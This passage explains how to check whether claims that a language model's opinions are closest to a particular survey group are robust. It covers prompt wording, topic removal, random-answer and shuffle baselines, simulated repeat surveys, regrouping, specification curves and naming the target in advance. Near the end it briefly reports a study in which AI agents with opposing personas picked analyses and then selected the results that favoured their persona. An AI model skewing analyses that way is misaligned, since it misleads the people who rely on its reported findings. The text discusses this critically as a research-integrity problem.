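Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and the Arabic-focused AceGPT refused the one on national pride under every prompt. Nguyen and Ahmad excluded these three model-question pairs instead of counting a refusal as a stable answer. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the other 117 pairs (42%) and above 2 in 14. It exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o and on two for GPT-4o-mini, although both models come from the same company and received the same prompts.

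Changing only the prompt's tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. Even so, all ten models that answered enough questions to have a position were in the self-expressive half of the map under the neutral prompts. The models' broad direction on the map was stable, but their exact positions, and therefore their nearest countries, often depended on the wording.

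The 42% figure depends on a deliberately strict formula that adds two spreads together. The usual rule for independent errors takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a smaller total. Under that rule, GPT-4o-mini's ratio on national pride falls from 1.2 to 0.86, and several other pairs also drop below 1. The highest ratio, 5.56 for AceGPT on abortion, comes from only five usable runs and nine usable prompts. Claude's ratios, however, may be too low, because the study recorded no variation between Claude's runs.

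The "signal" here is also the spread between models, but a closest-group study needs to tell groups apart. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer to a question, the ratio could be high even if that answer was clearly closer to one group than to another. A better check for this purpose is to calculate the lead separately under each prompt and compare its average with its spread. Averaging over items won't remove prompt effects that all go in the same direction, and both the friendly and the combative tones tended to move the models towards self-expressive and secular answers.

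Nguyen and Ahmad recommend leaving out questions with a ratio above 1, which would remove a median of four out of ten per model. The drawback for a closest-group study is that each model would then be compared on a different set of questions. They also recommend fixing the prompt in advance and reporting at least one alternative, which avoids this problem. Finally, they advise keeping the survey's original wording. When they asked about "the role of God" to avoid a refusal, that question became the noisiest of the ten, up from fifth with the original wording.

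### Leaving out topics and changing the survey

A lead can be well above its standard error and still come mostly from one topic. The check is to remove each topic in turn and recalculate every group's score. The published OpinionQA leads show how lopsided a topic would have to be for its removal to produce a tie between the top two groups:

| Topic removed | Items | Average lead needed on the topic: text-davinci-002, liberals over moderates | Average lead needed on the topic: text-davinci-003, liberals over the very liberal |
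|---|---|---|---|
| News, social media, data and privacy | 198 | 0.030 | 0.076 |
| Crime and security | 89 | 0.067 | 0.168 |
| Discrimination | 62 | 0.097 | 0.242 |
| Religion | 12 | 0.499 | Impossible (above 1) |

A moderate lean on the largest topic would be enough to account for text-davinci-002's lead. Even the largest possible lean on religion couldn't account for text-davinci-003's lead, because two closeness scores can't differ by more than 1.

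If the same group comes first all 23 times, no single topic is responsible for the result. This is weaker evidence than 23 independent confirmations, because any two of the reduced pools share most of their questions. Removing topics two at a time (253 pairs) is a stricter test. A still stricter one is to split the topics at random into two halves and check whether the same group comes first in both, since the halves share no questions.

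All of these pools still come from one survey organisation, so the result may depend on that organisation's choice of questions. A second survey can test this if it covers the same population and records the same traits. *Readable, Faithful, Used* suggests the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, as a cross-check on Pew data.

The second survey may put a different group first without contradicting the first survey. Suppose A leads B by 0.004 in one survey, with a standard error of 0.0045, and B leads A by 0.003 in the other, with a standard error of 0.004. The two results differ by 0.007, with a standard error of 0.006. Neither survey shows which group is closer, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

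### Comparing the result with known cases

Hong and colleagues point out that a moderate distance is hard to interpret without a baseline, and that the choice of baseline can determine whether a model counts as representative. The easiest baseline for a closest-group result is a random guesser that picks each answer option with equal probability. If the guesser has the same closest group as the model, by a similar margin, the ranking is no evidence that the model shares that group's opinions.

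Uniform answering is a poor baseline for a model that concentrates its answers on a few options. A researcher can instead keep the model's real answer distributions but randomly reassign them among items with the same number of options. The shuffled answers are exactly as concentrated as the real ones and favor the first option just as often, but they are unrelated to the questions. If the closest group's real lead is no larger than most of the leads from 1,000 shuffles, the model's answering habits are enough to explain it.

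The distance between the human groups provides another baseline. A model's lead for group A over group B can't exceed the average distance between A and B, so dividing the lead by that distance gives the lead as a share of its maximum. A lead of 0.004 is 20% of the maximum for groups that are 0.02 apart, but only 2% for groups 0.20 apart.

A researcher can also test the method on a case with a known answer by treating a random half of the moderates as the model. The other half should be the closest group. If liberals are often closer instead, the survey can't separate liberals from moderates reliably enough to rank them for a language model.

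*Readable, Faithful, Used* takes a similar approach to find the limit that survey noise sets. The study covers 169 groups defined by two traits, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, each with at least 30 respondents (the median is 132). It uses persona prompting with Mistral-7B and tests whether the model's answers to each question put the groups in the right order.

To estimate how well any predictor could match the survey's order of the groups, the study simulated repeat surveys. For each group and question, it drew two samples from the group's answer distribution, each the same size as the real sample, then compared the resulting orders of the groups. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.81 to 0.86, depending on the pair of traits. The study treats this as the most a perfect predictor could achieve, which is slightly too low because both simulated surveys are noisy, whereas a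 perfect predictor would add no noise. The model's answers reached only 0.06 to 0.11, so noise in the survey explains little of its failure.

These figures are for single questions. When the study averaged the distances between groups over many questions, two simulated surveys agreed almost perfectly (0.985 to 0.994).

For each pair of traits, the study drew 250 questions at random from those answered by at least 60% of the groups. Using only the questions that the most groups had answered would have covered few topics, because those questions were concentrated in two or three of the 15 polls.

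Another part of the study shows how much such a restriction can change a result. It compared the distances between groups inside the model with the distances between their survey answers. For groups defined by education and income, the correlation fell from 0.66 to 0.44 when the comparison used only questions that every group had answered. For age and party, it fell only from 0.68 to 0.64. For the three pairs of traits that included race, no question had answers from every group.

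The same simulation can test a closest-group result. The researcher keeps the model's answers fixed, draws new respondents for every group and counts how often the same group comes first. If that happens in only 60% of the simulated surveys, a real repeat of the survey might well produce a different closest group. Drawing whole respondents, with their weights and all their answers, is better than drawing answers to each question separately. Separate draws miss the errors that related questions share, so they make the ranking look more reliable than it is.

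### Redrawing the groups

Merging groups can change which one is closest without changing anyone's answers, so the researcher needs to repeat the ranking on the same items, with neighbouring groups merged and large groups split. For example, moderates might be closest to the model on a five-level ideology scale, but when liberals are merged with the very liberal, the combined group might be closest. The result then depends on how the scale is divided, and the data show at most that the model is closer to both moderates and liberals than to conservatives. Splitting groups makes the samples smaller, so the researcher also needs to repeat the simulated surveys for each new set of groups.

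### Running every defensible combination

The checks so far change one choice at a time, but choices can interact. A group might remain closest when either the weighting or the survey changes, but not when both do. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, proposed reporting the results of all reasonable specifications, meaning complete sets of analytical choices. A specification is reasonable if it fits the theory, is expected to be statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another.

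Simonsohn and colleagues' main example is a disputed finding that hurricanes with more feminine names cause more deaths, supposedly because people take them less seriously. They listed five decisions behind the finding, such as which storms to exclude and how to measure femininity, and the reasonable alternatives for each, which gave 1,728 combinations. Estimates of the effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Most were in the predicted direction, but only 37 were statistically significant.

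A specification curve plots the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one underneath, so readers can see which choices matter. To test the results as a whole, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the hurricanes' names many times and reran all 1,728 specifications each time, which showed what the curve would look like if names had no effect.

*IPMAN* (2026) uses the broader term "multiverse analysis" for specification curves and similar methods. Researchers have begun to apply it to language models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports results for 18 combinations of which tests and models to include and how to count unreadable answers. Choosing which tests to include is much like choosing an item pool.

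Here is an invented grid for one model and three groups. It has 12 combinations of item pool, weighting and survey. Each cell shows the closest group and its lead over the runner-up, and conservatives are always third:

| Items | What counts equally | Survey 1 | Survey 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Each item | Liberals, 0.004 | Moderates, 0.003 |
| All | Each topic | Moderates, 0.002 | Moderates, 0.005 |
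| Opinions only, no facts about respondents' lives | Each item | Liberals, 0.006 | Liberals, 0.001 |
| Opinions only, no facts about respondents' lives | Each topic | Liberals, 0.003 | Moderates, 0.002 |
| Divisive only | Each item | Liberals, 0.021 | Liberals, 0.012 |
| Divisive only | Each topic | Liberals, 0.015 | Liberals, 0.008 |

Liberals come first in eight combinations and moderates in four. The median lead of liberals over moderates is 0.0035. The choice of item pool matters most, since liberals come first in all four combinations that use divisive items but in only one of the four that use all items. The claims "closest to liberals on divisive questions" and "closer to liberals than to conservatives" hold up across the combinations, but the unqualified claim "closest to liberals" doesn't.

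*On Decision-Valued Maps and Representational Dependence* (2026) notes that specification curves suit continuous estimates, while a discrete result needs a map of where the answer changes. The closest group is a discrete result, so a report should include a grid like this one as well as the range of leads.

The count of eight out of 12 depends on which combinations the researcher includes, so it isn't a 67% probability that the model is closest to liberals. Adding a second list of divisive items, nearly identical to the first, could raise the count to 12 out of 16 without any new evidence, which is why Simonsohn and colleagues exclude redundant specifications. The combinations also share items and respondents, so they tend to agree even when the result is due to chance. Rerunning all 12 combinations on the shuffled answers described above shows how often liberals would come first in eight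 or more if the model's answers were unrelated to the questions.

### Naming the target in advance

Miller's larger population of questions is hypothetical, and Pew didn't draw its items from it at random. A standard error therefore describes what might happen with other questions of the kind Pew asks. Resampling Pew's items can't show which group would be closest on questions that a different organisation would ask. Because no list of questions covers every opinion a person can hold, someone has to decide which questions matter for the claim.

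The target also includes the population, the groups, the weighting, the model version and the prompt. The question "Which of five ideology groups of American adults is closest to this model's default answers on the OpinionQA items, each counted once?" has a definite answer, unlike the broader question "Whose opinions does the model hold?" Nguyen and Ahmad add that even perfectly stable answers might not measure in a model the values that the questions measure in people.

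The order matters because a researcher who chooses the target after seeing the result can choose one that fits it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with opposing personas produced 4,392 specifications from the same international survey data on immigration and welfare. The agents tried different kinds of analysis depending on their persona, then selected results that suited it. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest that researchers register the full set of specifications before running any of them. Without this registration, a researcher with the invented grid above could publish any of eight defensible analyses that favour liberals or any of four that favour moderates, and readers could not tell that the others existed.
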